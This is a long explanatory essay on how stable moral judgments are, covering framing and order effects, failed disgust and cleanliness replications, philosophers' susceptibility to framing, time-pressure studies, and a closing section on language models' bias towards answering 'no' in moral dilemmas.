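Judgments about the dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable. Correlations between the two sessions ranged from 0.55 for Gas to 0.74 for a case about a crying baby, and the overall correlation was 0.66. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires on general moral principles. But a correlation depends partly on how much people disagree with one another. If nearly everyone rejects a principle, a few careless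 answers can produce a low correlation even though hardly anyone has changed sides.

So people's answers contradict the first premise of the argument from brittleness even without any rewording. They are consistent with the weaker premise that whoever has a concept *mostly* keeps the same answer, since about three-quarters of the answers stayed on the same side.

### Separating the wording from the noise

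Self-disagreement also complicates the most obvious measure of a framing effect, the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which a change of presentation reverses the verdict. The threshold model shows how much. Suppose each person answers twice, opinion is evenly divided, and a person's inclinations on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.66. If the wording is identical both times, the share of people who end up on different sides is

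arccos(0.66)/π ≈ 27 percent

The observed figure for full reversals was lower, probably because people could choose "Neither" and because opinion on some of the dilemmas was one-sided.

If the two wordings differ by a d of 0.50, which moves the group by 20 points, the model's flip rate rises by only about 4 points, to 31 percent. In that case, 25.5 percent of people change in the direction of the wording and 5.8 percent change against it. A d of 0.22, which moves the group by 9 points, raises the flip rate by less than 1 point, to 28 percent.

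If 31 percent of people change their answer when a dilemma is reworded, an experimenter could easily attribute all of those changes to the wording, although 27 percent would have changed anyway. The difference between the percentages changing in each direction is more informative, because random changes go both ways and largely cancel out, while a wording effect shifts answers in a particular direction. In the example, that difference is 25.5 minus 5.8, or about 20 points, which matches the gap between the groups.

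### Whether framing undermines moral intuitions

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University, has used framing effects to attack moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. In Demaree-Cotton's account, his argument of 2008 runs:

1. If moral intuitions arise in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, they need support from an inference.
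2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable.
3. In a wide range of situations, framing changes people's moral intuitions.
4. We should be aware of this.
5. So in those situations moral intuitions need support from an inference.

The second step relies on the idea that someone who approves of pulling the lever under one description but condemns it under another must be wrong in one of the two cases. This assumes that the two descriptions are morally equivalent, which some psychologists dispute.

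Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but objects that the second is too quick. Eyesight sometimes fails, but few philosophers conclude that nobody is justified in believing what they see. To show that an intuition is unreliable, Sinnott-Armstrong would have to show that the frame is likely enough to *determine* it, meaning that the person would have given an incompatible answer if the frame alone had been different.

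In the Mazda experiment, the two orders produced 88 and 66 percent, so Demaree-Cotton subtracted to estimate a 22 percent chance that order determined someone's answer and a 78 percent chance that it didn't. She did the same for every suitable result she knew of. Across the 30 with a statistically significant effect, she estimated that an average of 80 percent of people would have given the same answer under the other presentation, and the lowest figure was 60 percent. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief isn't justified if the chance of error is as high as 45 percent. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 percent is good enough for a belief to be justified until something counts against it, though she admits that her intuition about this isn't very strong.

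McDonald and colleagues object that the difference between two groups isn't the probability that a frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgment. They are right, because the difference gives only the smallest possible share of people whose judgments would change with the frame. Demaree-Cotton's 80 percent is therefore the highest stability compatible with the results. She assumed that nobody would change in the unexpected direction, and the repeated dilemmas make that assumption hard to defend.

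Their averages don't support their further claim that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. A d of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of about 20 percentage points, which her method would convert to 80 percent stability, the same figure she reached. After the correction for publication bias, it would give 91 percent. The two sides agree on how large the gap between groups typically is but disagree about what it means.

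The agreement is more striking because the two analyses used largely different evidence. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley cases on the grounds that choosing what to do differs from judging what is right. McDonald and colleagues also meant to exclude mere choices, but they counted decisions made for other people as moral judgments, so most of their results come from the disease problem and its adaptations.

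A judgment determined by its frame can still be right. If one of two contrary answers is correct and both frames are equally common, such judgments are right half the time. Framing that determined 20 percent of judgments would then make 10 percent of all judgments wrong. To reach Sinnott-Armstrong's 45 percent through framing alone, frames would have to determine 90 percent of judgments. In the 1981 disease problem, which is an extreme case, at least half the answers depended on the wording, implying an error rate of at least 25 percent.

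The other 80 percent of judgments may still be unreliable. Demaree-Cotton treats them as reliable because they stay the same, but a person can give the same wrong answer under every wording. Framing experiments can show that some judgments are mistaken, but not that any are correct.

Another argument for Sinnott-Armstrong's side is that several irrelevant influences may act at once outside the laboratory. If five independent influences each had a 20 percent chance of determining a judgment, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Demaree-Cotton raised this objection herself and said that nobody had yet studied how different frames combine. In 2021 McDonald and colleagues still called the question open.

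When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated dilemmas after a week with the same wording and order, 14 percent of answers reversed. Those reversals reflect nearly everything else that can change in a week, including tiredness, mood, surroundings and carelessness. If many strong influences of this kind acted independently, more answers should have reversed.

Demaree-Cotton also argues that laboratory dilemmas exaggerate the problem because they are strange cases about which people have weak opinions. Outside ethics, framing effects tend to shrink or disappear when people hold firm opinions. The results for single cases fit this argument. Order hardly affected judgments about Footbridge, and only 10 percent of answers to it reversed in a week, against 20 percent for Gas, which closely resembles Switch. In Transplant, only 8 percent reversed. But some of this stability is to be expected when nearly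 everyone gives the same answer, because few people are then close to changing their minds.

McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptable amount of unreliability depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of many patients who need a ventilator when only one is available. If 80 percent stability is enough, a doctor may start from a firm intuition about who should get it, unless there is a reason to doubt that intuition. If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, the doctor needs an argument before trusting the intuition at all.

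## Cues outside the dilemma and the replication record

Mood and surroundings are incidental cues, meaning they are not part of the case a person is judging. From 2005 onwards, several psychologists reported that a bad smell or a nasty taste could make people condemn the same act more harshly. Such results would give the human-error reply its most striking examples, since nobody thinks the smell of a room bears on whether bribery is wrong.

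The researchers were testing the idea that moral verdicts come from quick feelings and that people look for reasons afterwards. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain why disgust suits such a test better than anger. People usually get angry because they already think somebody has done wrong, but rotting food disgusts them even if nobody has done anything wrong.

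### Hypnosis, soap and a bitter drink

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized 64 people who were easy to hypnotize and told them to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a certain word, and to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half the groups and "often" for the rest. Everyone then read six stories of wrongdoing, three of which contained their word. In one story, a congressman either "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed by" it. To check that the hypnosis had worked, assistants later offered cookies and said, "Take as many as you want." People hypnotized to find "take" disgusting took about half as many as the others.

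Wheatley and Haidt analysed only the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, these people rated the wrongness of the acts at 74 when the story contained their word and 65 when it didn't. In a second experiment, Wheatley and Haidt analysed 63 of 94 people, whose ratings were 73 and 70. That difference was statistically significant on a test that gives less weight to extreme answers, but not on the standard one.

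The second experiment also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student representative, "often picks" or "tries to take" discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. His average rating for wrongness rose from 3 to 14 when the story contained the reader's word, and one participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." But 14 is near the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale, so the typical reader presumably did not condemn Dan, though a few people did.

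Simone Schnall, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues tried other sources of disgust in 2008. They sprayed a foul smell, sat people at a filthy desk, asked them to write about something disgusting, or showed them a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a man digs through a filthy toilet. According to Landy and Goodwin, the smell made moral judgments harsher in general, but the other three methods did so only among people who pay close attention to their own bodies.

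If disgust makes people harsher, cleanliness might make them more lenient. Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008), in *With a Clean Conscience*, had 40 students make sentences out of jumbled words, which for half of them included words such as "pure" and "washed". All the students then rated how wrong six acts were, including keeping the money from a lost wallet, from 0 to 9. Those who had seen the cleanliness words gave an average of 5.0 and the others 5.8, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In a second experiment, 43 students watched the *Trainspotting* scene, and about half then washed their hands, supposedly to keep the next room clean. Rating the same acts from 1 to 7, those who had washed gave an average of about 4.7, compared with 5.4 for the rest.

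The largest effect came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz in 2011. They gave 57 people a drink of Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive), berry punch or water, and then the six stories from the first hypnosis experiment. After they excluded three people who guessed the purpose, 15 remained in the bitter group. These 15 judged the acts more harshly than either of the other groups did, by more than a standard deviation.

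### What happened when others tried again

Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both cleanliness experiments using Schnall's materials. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, combined results from 11 repetitions of the taste experiment at eight universities. Landy and Goodwin list another test of a foul smell and a study that used training instead of hypnosis to get people to associate the word "part" with disgust.

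The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, with positive numbers for effects in the predicted direction.

| Cue | Original result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust at a word | 0.53 (45 people) | 0.25 (63 people, second hypnosis experiment); 0.11 (61 people, trained association) |
| Foul smell | 0.75 (120 people) | 0.10 (58 people) |
| Words about cleanliness | 0.60 (40 people) | 0.01 (208 people) |
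| Hand-washing | 0.85 (43 people) | −0.01 (126 people) |
| Bitter drink | 1.09 against water, 1.22 against punch (54 people) | Not reliably different from zero (1,137 people) |

Johnson and colleagues chose their sample sizes to have a 99 percent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. Their results don't rule out small effects, since the confidence interval for the cleanliness words runs from about −0.3 to 0.3. But Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the original experiment, with its 40 people, had only a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, and the new result was significantly smaller than that. If cleanliness words do have an effect, it is too small for the original experiment to have detected reliably.

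Schnall (2014), in *Clean Data*, replied that the new participants had judged the acts too harshly for the test to work. In the group that saw only neutral words, 38 percent of the ratings were at the top of the scale, compared with 28 percent in her experiment. If someone's disapproval is far above the top of the scale, softening it slightly won't change the rating. She also cited two independent repetitions of the word experiment that found effects of 0.47 and 0.48.

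Johnson and colleagues replied in *Hunting for Artifacts* that there was still no effect when they excluded the top ratings. Dropping people because of their answers is a crude check. Their better argument concerned the only story that had shown a statistically significant effect by itself in Schnall's word experiment. In her neutral group, 70 percent had given that story the top rating, compared with 56 percent in the replication. Schnall had found an effect despite more top ratings, so they are a poor explanation for its absence in the replication.

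They also ran the word experiment online with 736 students and again found no effect. Schnall objected that nobody can tell whether people online are concentrating on the word task. But Huang (2014) reported in *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* that cleanliness words made people more lenient when they put *little* effort into the study. It is hard to defend the effect by arguing both that inattention hid it and that it depends on low effort. The theory is also flexible about the direction of the effect. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2010 that feeling clean makes people *harsher*, supposedly because they feel virtuous.

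The taste experiment also replicated poorly. When Ghelfi and colleagues combined the 11 studies, every confidence interval included zero, and some estimates went in the wrong direction. The original effect had seemed especially strong among conservatives, but the original study had only 19 of them. The new studies had 142, and the effect did not reliably appear among them either. One analysis of the pooled answers did find harsher judgments after bitters than after water, but no such difference between bitters and punch. Disgust should have produced both differences, since punch isn't disgusting.

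### Fifty experiments on disgust

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments in which researchers induced disgust unrelated to the case being judged. The average effect on judgments was d = 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. On the bell-curve model used earlier for wording, a shift this large would change the share of people who condemn an act by at most about 4 percentage points.

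Even that estimate is probably too high. The 31 published experiments averaged 0.17, while the 19 unpublished ones averaged 0.03, and the published set contained suspiciously few small studies with weak results. The same kind of correction for missing studies that lowered the wording estimate to 0.22 lowered this one to −0.01. Its interval, from −0.12 to 0.10, includes zero, unlike the one for wording.

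Sample size is another reason for doubt. Landy and Goodwin calculate that a simple two-group experiment would need 2,598 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. The largest experiment they found had 375. If the true effect is that small, most of the experiments that reported a clear result must have done so by chance or detected something other than the effect of disgust.

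Landy and Goodwin suggest that the harsher judgments could come from disapproval people already felt. A filthy desk may annoy people who expected a clean one, and viewers of *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the addict. This possibility is a serious problem for a theory about disgust, but it matters less to the human-error reply. Annoyance with an experimenter is as irrelevant to whether bribery is wrong as a bad smell is, so the effect would still be an example of human error if it were reliable.

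Experiments with tastes and smells were an apparent exception, with an average d of 0.37. But that average came from only eight results, and two of the largest were from the 2011 taste experiment. It doesn't include the 11 repetitions, which came later.

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied to the meta-analysis with *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. Landy and Goodwin answered with *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. The raw average was positive and statistically reliable, so the dispute is largely about how much weight to give the missing studies. The taste experiment has since failed to replicate, which strengthens Landy and Goodwin's case.

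Disgust and morality may still be connected. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted also tend to judge more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23. But this correlation compares people by a lasting trait, so it can't show that an irrelevant cue changes anyone's judgment.

### Judges before and after a meal

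In a study of real decisions often cited alongside these experiments, Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 percent again after a food break. Many readers concluded that judges are harsher when hungry.

Critics pointed out that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, tended to come last before a break, so at least part of the drop in parole approvals could reflect the cases rather than the judges' hunger. The laboratory experiments avoided this problem by assigning people to conditions at random, but their effects mostly shrank or vanished in later tests.

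### Why framing belongs in a separate list

Priming means exposing people to something, such as words about cleanliness, that is supposed to influence a later response without their realizing it. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) recalls that researchers used to treat priming and framing effects as evidence that almost any small thing can sway people's judgments. He argues that this view should be abandoned because priming effects in social psychology have repeatedly failed to replicate, while framing effects have replicated. The title is a little too broad. After a reader pointed out that priming does affect simple tasks such as detecting a word, Knobe limited his claim in the text to social psychology.

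He explains framing differently. In the disease problem, he finds the certain option right when he reads about lives saved and the gamble right when he reads about deaths. He is also sure that the two versions must have the same answer. These three intuitions can't all be correct, but a person can have all of them at once, and each can be stable. On this view, rewording a case brings out one of several conflicting opinions that people already had, rather than putting them in a different mood.

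Knobe's suggestion explains how wording could have a large effect even if smells have almost none. But it doesn't explain why people reversed 14 percent of their answers to identical dilemmas after a week. Those reversals show that some moral judgments are unstable as well as inconsistent.

Anyone making the human-error reply should therefore cite the two kinds of study separately. Even after allowing for unpublished studies, there is good evidence that people change their moral judgments when a dilemma is reworded but nothing relevant has changed. The evidence that a smell, a drink or clean hands can change those judgments is weak. A reply that relies on these examples could fail if they turn out to be wrong, even though the evidence on wording would be unaffected.

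The incidental effects would have been modest evidence even if they had replicated. Most of these experiments measured how severely people condemned an act. When the rating of a congressman's bribe-taking rose from 79 to 91 on a scale of wrongness, for example, people judged it wrong in both conditions. Rewording a dilemma is also closer to an attack on a network than an outside cue is. The attack on the bear changed the picture, and Tversky and Kahneman changed the text their students read, but a smell does not change the case being judged.

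## Whether the moral shifts are errors, and whether reflection removes them

Rewording a dilemma exposes a fault in people's judgment only if it changes nothing relevant. In the disease problem, 200 people live and 400 die under either wording. But people infer more from a sentence than its numbers, and some psychologists argue that participants in framing experiments respond sensibly to what the wording suggests.

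### What "half empty" tells a listener

A cup with water up to the middle is both half full and half empty. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but people don't use them interchangeably. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that people were more likely to call a cup half empty if it had started out full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore guess that the cup was full earlier.

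Some invented numbers show how much the listener learns. Suppose people say "half empty" 70 percent of the time about a glass that used to be full, and 30 percent of the time about one that used to be empty. If the listener thought both histories equally likely beforehand, then after hearing "half empty" the probability that the glass used to be full is

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

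After "half full" it is 0.3. A host who fetches another bottle on hearing one description but not the other has made no mistake.

Sher and McKenzie (2006) conclude in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that a framing effect isn't irrational just because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. The descriptions must also be information equivalent, meaning that a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Speakers tend to mention whichever quality is higher than they expected or higher than it was before. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie discuss a medical treatment that people like better when they read how many patients survive than how many die. A doctor who cites the number of survivors may be hinting that the treatment does better than most.

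The same reasoning could apply to Switch, the trolley case with the lever. Someone who describes pulling the lever as killing one man probably disapproves of it, and a listener who trusts the speaker might take the wording as advice not to pull it.

Psychologists usually suppose that listeners infer such information from the speaker's choice of words, but Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, considers whether it could be part of what the words mean. If it were, "half full" and "half empty" would not mean quite the same thing.

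This account works best for descriptions of a single quality, such as how full a glass is. It fits the disease problem less well. Both versions say that 600 people are expected to die, so readers don't have to guess the starting point from the wording. It also explains little about order effects, since the order of two dilemmas doesn't describe either of them.

In an experiment, experimenters assign the wordings at random, so the wording carries no information. Participants can't be expected to know that. They apply a habit that works well in conversation to a situation where it doesn't, so their response is a shortcut in the sense used earlier for networks. A network that relies on a faint texture is also using a cue that predicted the right label in its training pictures. Anyone who excuses people because the cue is usually informative should excuse some of the networks' errors for the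 same reason.

### "At least 200"

David Mandel made a more specific objection to the disease problem in 2014. He argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". The wording makes this reading natural, because it gives both possible outcomes of the gamble but leaves out what happens to everyone else under the certain option.

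The popular choices make sense if people read the stated numbers as minimums. The gamble saves 200 people on average. Someone who takes "200 will be saved" as a minimum might expect the certain option to save 250, and should prefer it to the gamble. Someone who takes "400 will die" as a minimum might expect 450 deaths and only 150 survivors, and should prefer the gamble.

Mandel got the usual framing effect with the original wording. When he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the effect disappeared or became much weaker. In another experiment, the effect appeared among participants who took the number in the certain option as a minimum, but not among those who took it as exact.

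Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson then repeated the test with the word "exactly". *Exactly* (2013), a post on their research-methods blog Data Colada, responded to Mandel's paper before its formal publication and reported that the framing effect survives the more precise wording. This result, which differs from Mandel's, matters more than his comparison between people who read the numbers differently. Mandel could not assign those readings at random, so the people who took 200 as a minimum may have differed from the others in other ways. Adding a word to half the questionnaires avoids that problem. The "at least" reading probably explains some people's choices, but it's a doubtful explanation of the whole effect.

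### Philosophers who already knew the problems

If the shifts are errors, we might expect people trained in ethics to make fewer of them. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Nearly all the philosophers had doctorates. More than three-quarters said they already knew the trolley problem and the principle most often used to explain it, and 62 percent knew about framing effects.

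Each participant first judged two trolley cases in random order. One was always Switch. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the trolley's path, or Drop, in which someone drops a person into its path through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second | Size of the difference (Cohen's d) |
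|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The average verdict on Switch therefore moved from slightly good to slightly bad after people had judged a nastier case. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Only 24 percent gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45 percent when Push came first.

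Participants then read two disaster problems, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people dying. In one problem a disease threatened 800 people, and in the other a nuclear meltdown threatened 600. On the first problem, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32 percent under the "saved" wording, compared with 83 and 43 percent of the other academics. The philosophers' 47-point gap is almost as large as the gap Tversky and Kahneman found among students in 1981, and well above the average in later research.

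Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and thinking about how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case". The scenario stayed on the screen, and these participants could not answer until 15 seconds after they had finished reading. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

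The instructions changed people's answers. In the reflective group, 39 percent gave the two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the others. But reflection did not detectably reduce the effect of order or wording.

Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were swayed as much as other philosophers. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the two trolley cases equally in one order and 56 percent did in the other. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. There were only 99 specialists, so this isn't good evidence that they are more easily swayed, but it doesn't suggest that they are less so.

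The evidence that training doesn't help is stronger for wording than for order. The analysis measured both effects in log odds. For wording, the confidence interval makes it unlikely that the framing effect is more than about 15 percent smaller among philosophers than among other academics. For the order of the trolley cases, the interval runs from a slightly larger effect among philosophers to one about 70 percent smaller. Philosophical training could therefore give some protection against order effects, but this study was too small to establish that.

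Other kinds of experts haven't done better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts showed *larger* framing effects in the disease problem than college students did. In *Moral Intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether it matters if the reader or someone else would be doing the act. The difference affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, but in a different direction. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later research has confirmed the findings on philosophers.

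Schwitzgebel and Cushman say their result surprised them. They still doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on trolley cases, would change her verdict depending on the order of the cases. But they found no level of expertise at which the effect disappeared.

### What happened on the second problem

The disaster problems also test Mandel's explanation. If people choose as they do because they read the numbers as minimums, the wording should affect both problems equally, but it had a much larger effect on the first. On that problem, 82 percent of all participants chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 39 percent under the "saved" wording. The odds ratios that Schwitzgebel and Cushman report imply that the figures for the second problem were about 61 and 59 percent.

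Experts on framing should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact, yet they were no less affected. This evidence counts against Mandel but isn't decisive. People may have wanted to give matching answers to two similar problems, which could have hidden the effect of how they still read the numbers.

The near-equal figures on the second problem do not reflect a correction. Everyone who read the "die" wording second had read the "saved" wording first. Their support for the gamble rose from 39 to 61 percent between the two problems, so at least 22 percent of them switched from the certain option to the gamble. In the other group, at least 23 percent switched the opposite way. The earlier answer influenced people in the opposite direction from the new wording, and the two effects happened to cancel out in the averages. The problems also differed in their numbers and type of disaster,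 but neither difference explains why people switched in opposite directions.

### Whether order can be a reason

People might also change their verdict on the second case because they learned something from the first. A woman who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may notice that pulling the lever also kills one person to save five, and think worse of it. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that most experiments on order effects can't rule this out, because they record each answer before the participant has seen all the cases.

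Schwitzgebel replied that specialists are unlikely to learn anything new about the trolley problem from a short questionnaire. That seems right for people who teach it, but it's less convincing for the comparison group, only 9 percent of whom knew the problem.

Regina Rini found the philosophers' behaviour puzzling for a different reason. Philosophers familiar with trolley cases should be able to repeat their views from memory, whatever the order of the questions, unless they had never settled on an answer. Peter Singer, for example, has argued for decades that people who would rescue a drowning child should also help the distant poor, and he would give the same view if someone asked him about it at a conference. Rini thought philosophers without settled answers pose no threat to philosophy as long as they don't rely on their unsettled intuitions. Partly in response to her, the 2015 study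 included a question about whether participants had stable opinions, and those who claimed to have them did no better. She answered that few professionals will admit in a survey that their opinions are unstable. If she is right, some people in the supposedly stable group didn't have stable opinions, and the study can't show how steady the others were.

### From cases to principles

Philosophers might have ordinary intuitions but be unusually good at deciding which ones to keep. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe an early version of the research on philosophers, with about 280 participants, as a test of this idea.

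The principle was the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. It would explain why pushing the man is worse than pulling the lever, because the pushed man's body stops the trolley, whereas the man on the side track only happens to be there. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, asked participants about the principle after they had judged all the cases. Everyone had seen the same material by then, so the objection about learning from the first case is much weaker.

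Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they saw Switch first, and 46 percent if they saw Push first. The researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who doesn't. When both pairs came in the order that makes people see a difference between the cases, 70 percent accepted the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both came in the opposite order. For people with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. Schwitzgebel thinks that the order influenced some philosophers' verdicts and that they then chose a principle to justify them.

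That would be a worse failing than an unstable verdict on one case, since people use principles to correct their verdicts. But a 2015 study did not find the effect again. In it, 59 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second, and the confidence interval excludes a difference as large as the earlier 16 points. Unlike the earlier study, the 2015 study replaced Push with Drop for half the participants, told half to reflect, and left out the cases about moral luck. Only 66 philosophers saw Push without instructions to reflect and had not heard of the earlier research, which is too few to settle the matter.

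The 2015 study did find that philosophers' opinion of another principle depended on which cases they had seen. Of those who had read Drop, 32 percent said it was morally better to do necessary harm face to face than at a distance, compared with 22 percent of those who had read Push. A reader might reasonably take a vivid example as evidence about a principle, so this result is weaker evidence of error than an order effect would be.

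### Eight seconds or three minutes

Researchers can also study reflection by preventing it. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory holds that people have a quick emotional reaction against harming someone with their own hands, and need time and effort to overrule it to save more lives. If so, people in a hurry should refuse more often to sacrifice one person for several.

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested this on 67 psychology students in Basel. The students read ten dilemmas and said whether the proposed act was morally right. After reading each dilemma, half had at most 8 seconds to answer, and the rest had to wait 3 minutes before answering. In a second experiment, 80 students either answered as quickly and intuitively as they could or took as long as they liked.

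| Type of dilemma | Answered "no" with an 8-second limit | Answered "no" after 3 minutes | Answered "no" when told to be quick | Answered "no" when told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal harm as a means | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Personal harm as a side effect | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Impersonal harm | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

In both experiments, only the first row shows a statistically reliable difference. That difference comes from three dilemmas, about a submarine, a crying baby and an overcrowded lifeboat. The theory had predicted an effect only there, which makes the pattern more impressive.

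However, careful thought may not have produced the difference. Suter and Hertwig distracted another 34 students for 3 minutes and then asked for an intuitive answer. These students said "no" 31 percent of the time, the same rate as students who had spent the 3 minutes deliberating. Suter and Hertwig suggest that people can overcome their first reaction unconsciously. Alternatively, the countdown itself may have made people more cautious about approving of a killing, though that wouldn't explain the second experiment, which had no countdown.

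A much larger study, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), tested 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States on four dilemmas. Some answered under time pressure and others after a delay. In a separate experiment, some people did a distracting mental task while answering. Neither time pressure nor the distracting task affected moral judgments. Two of the dilemmas, Footbridge and the lifeboat, involve personal harm of the kind that had produced the effect in Basel, so the study had a fair chance of detecting it.

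Tinghög and colleagues point out that most earlier studies were small and used different methods, and their results often conflicted. Cummins and Cummins had also found, in several experiments with 508 people in total, that people under time pressure were less likely to choose to sacrifice one person. The large null result makes a strong general effect of time unlikely, but time could still affect decisions in a few evenly balanced dilemmas.

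Even a reliable effect of thinking time would not show that time corrects mistakes. If people disapprove of throwing a passenger out of the lifeboat after thinking for 3 seconds but approve after 3 minutes, the experiment doesn't show which answer was better. To test for correction, researchers have to vary both the time and the wording, and see whether the wording matters less when people have longer. A 2018 experiment of this kind, using several versions of the disease problem, found larger framing effects when people had to decide quickly. Haste can apparently increase them, even though reflection beyond the usual half-minute or so did not detectably reduce them for Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants.

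### Looking longer and thinking longer

Extra time reduces errors on altered photographs more than it reduces the effect of wording on moral judgments. Without a time limit, people labelled most of the altered photographs of cats and dogs correctly. No study of moral framing has found that extra time brings people who read different wordings anywhere near that level of agreement.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because a longer look at a photograph gives the viewer new information as the eyes move to the whiskers and the ears, while someone who has read a dilemma already has all the facts. Seeing the dilemma described the other way would be more like a second look at a picture, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman only asked people to imagine other descriptions. People do correct some framing errors when the problem is presented clearly enough, as with Tversky and Kahneman's money choices,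 but that problem had a provably better answer and the lifeboat dilemma does not.

The moral cases are also harder however much time people have, because Suter and Hertwig deliberately chose dilemmas that divided people about evenly. A photograph of a cat with a faint perturbation is still mostly evidence for "cat", and the viewer only needs time to take it in, but a picture halfway between a cat and a dog would still divide people however long they looked. Push is more like the cat photograph, since most people condemn it, and the order of the dilemmas shifted its rating by only 0.3 points, compared with a full point for Switch.

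The visual task most like an evenly balanced dilemma is the choice between two altered images of omelettes, where people showed a small bias even without a time limit. Extra time therefore seems to help when the case contains strong evidence for one answer, and to help much less when it doesn't.

The weaker premise, that anyone who has a concept keeps the same answer *when given time*, therefore works for labelling clear photographs, where people mostly do keep the same answer. Applied to the Switch dilemma, it would imply that many professors of ethics lack the concept of a morally bad act.

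## People and language models given the same changes of wording

Several studies have given reworded moral cases to both people and language models. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. To make a chatbot such as ChatGPT, companies fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers. The human-error reply applies to changes of wording that sway people and models about equally, but not to those that sway only models.

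### A preference for the word "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models either to advise people on realistic dilemmas or to answer as a person would. Their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the good of the group. When a moral rule conflicted with weighing up harms and benefits, people often preferred inaction. The models showed this preference more strongly and usually recommended inaction.

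In the second study, with 474 people, most of the models leaned towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, a bias that people did not share. Their advice could therefore flip with the wording of the question. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot, "Should I report my colleague?" The answer "no" means keeping quiet. If she asks, "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", the same answer means reporting him. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

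Researchers need both versions of the question to tell these biases apart, because a model that answers "no" to the nurse's first question may be favouring inaction or just favouring the word. Let *a* be the share of answers that would recommend acting if the model had no preference between the words, and *b* the pull towards "no". Then the share that recommends acting is

a − b when the question is "Should I act?"

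a + b when the question is "Should I hold back?"

If a hypothetical model recommends acting 25 percent of the time under the first wording and 55 percent under the second, *a* is the average, 40 percent, and *b* is half the gap, 15 points. Anyone who used only the first wording would underestimate the model's overall tendency to recommend acting by 15 points.

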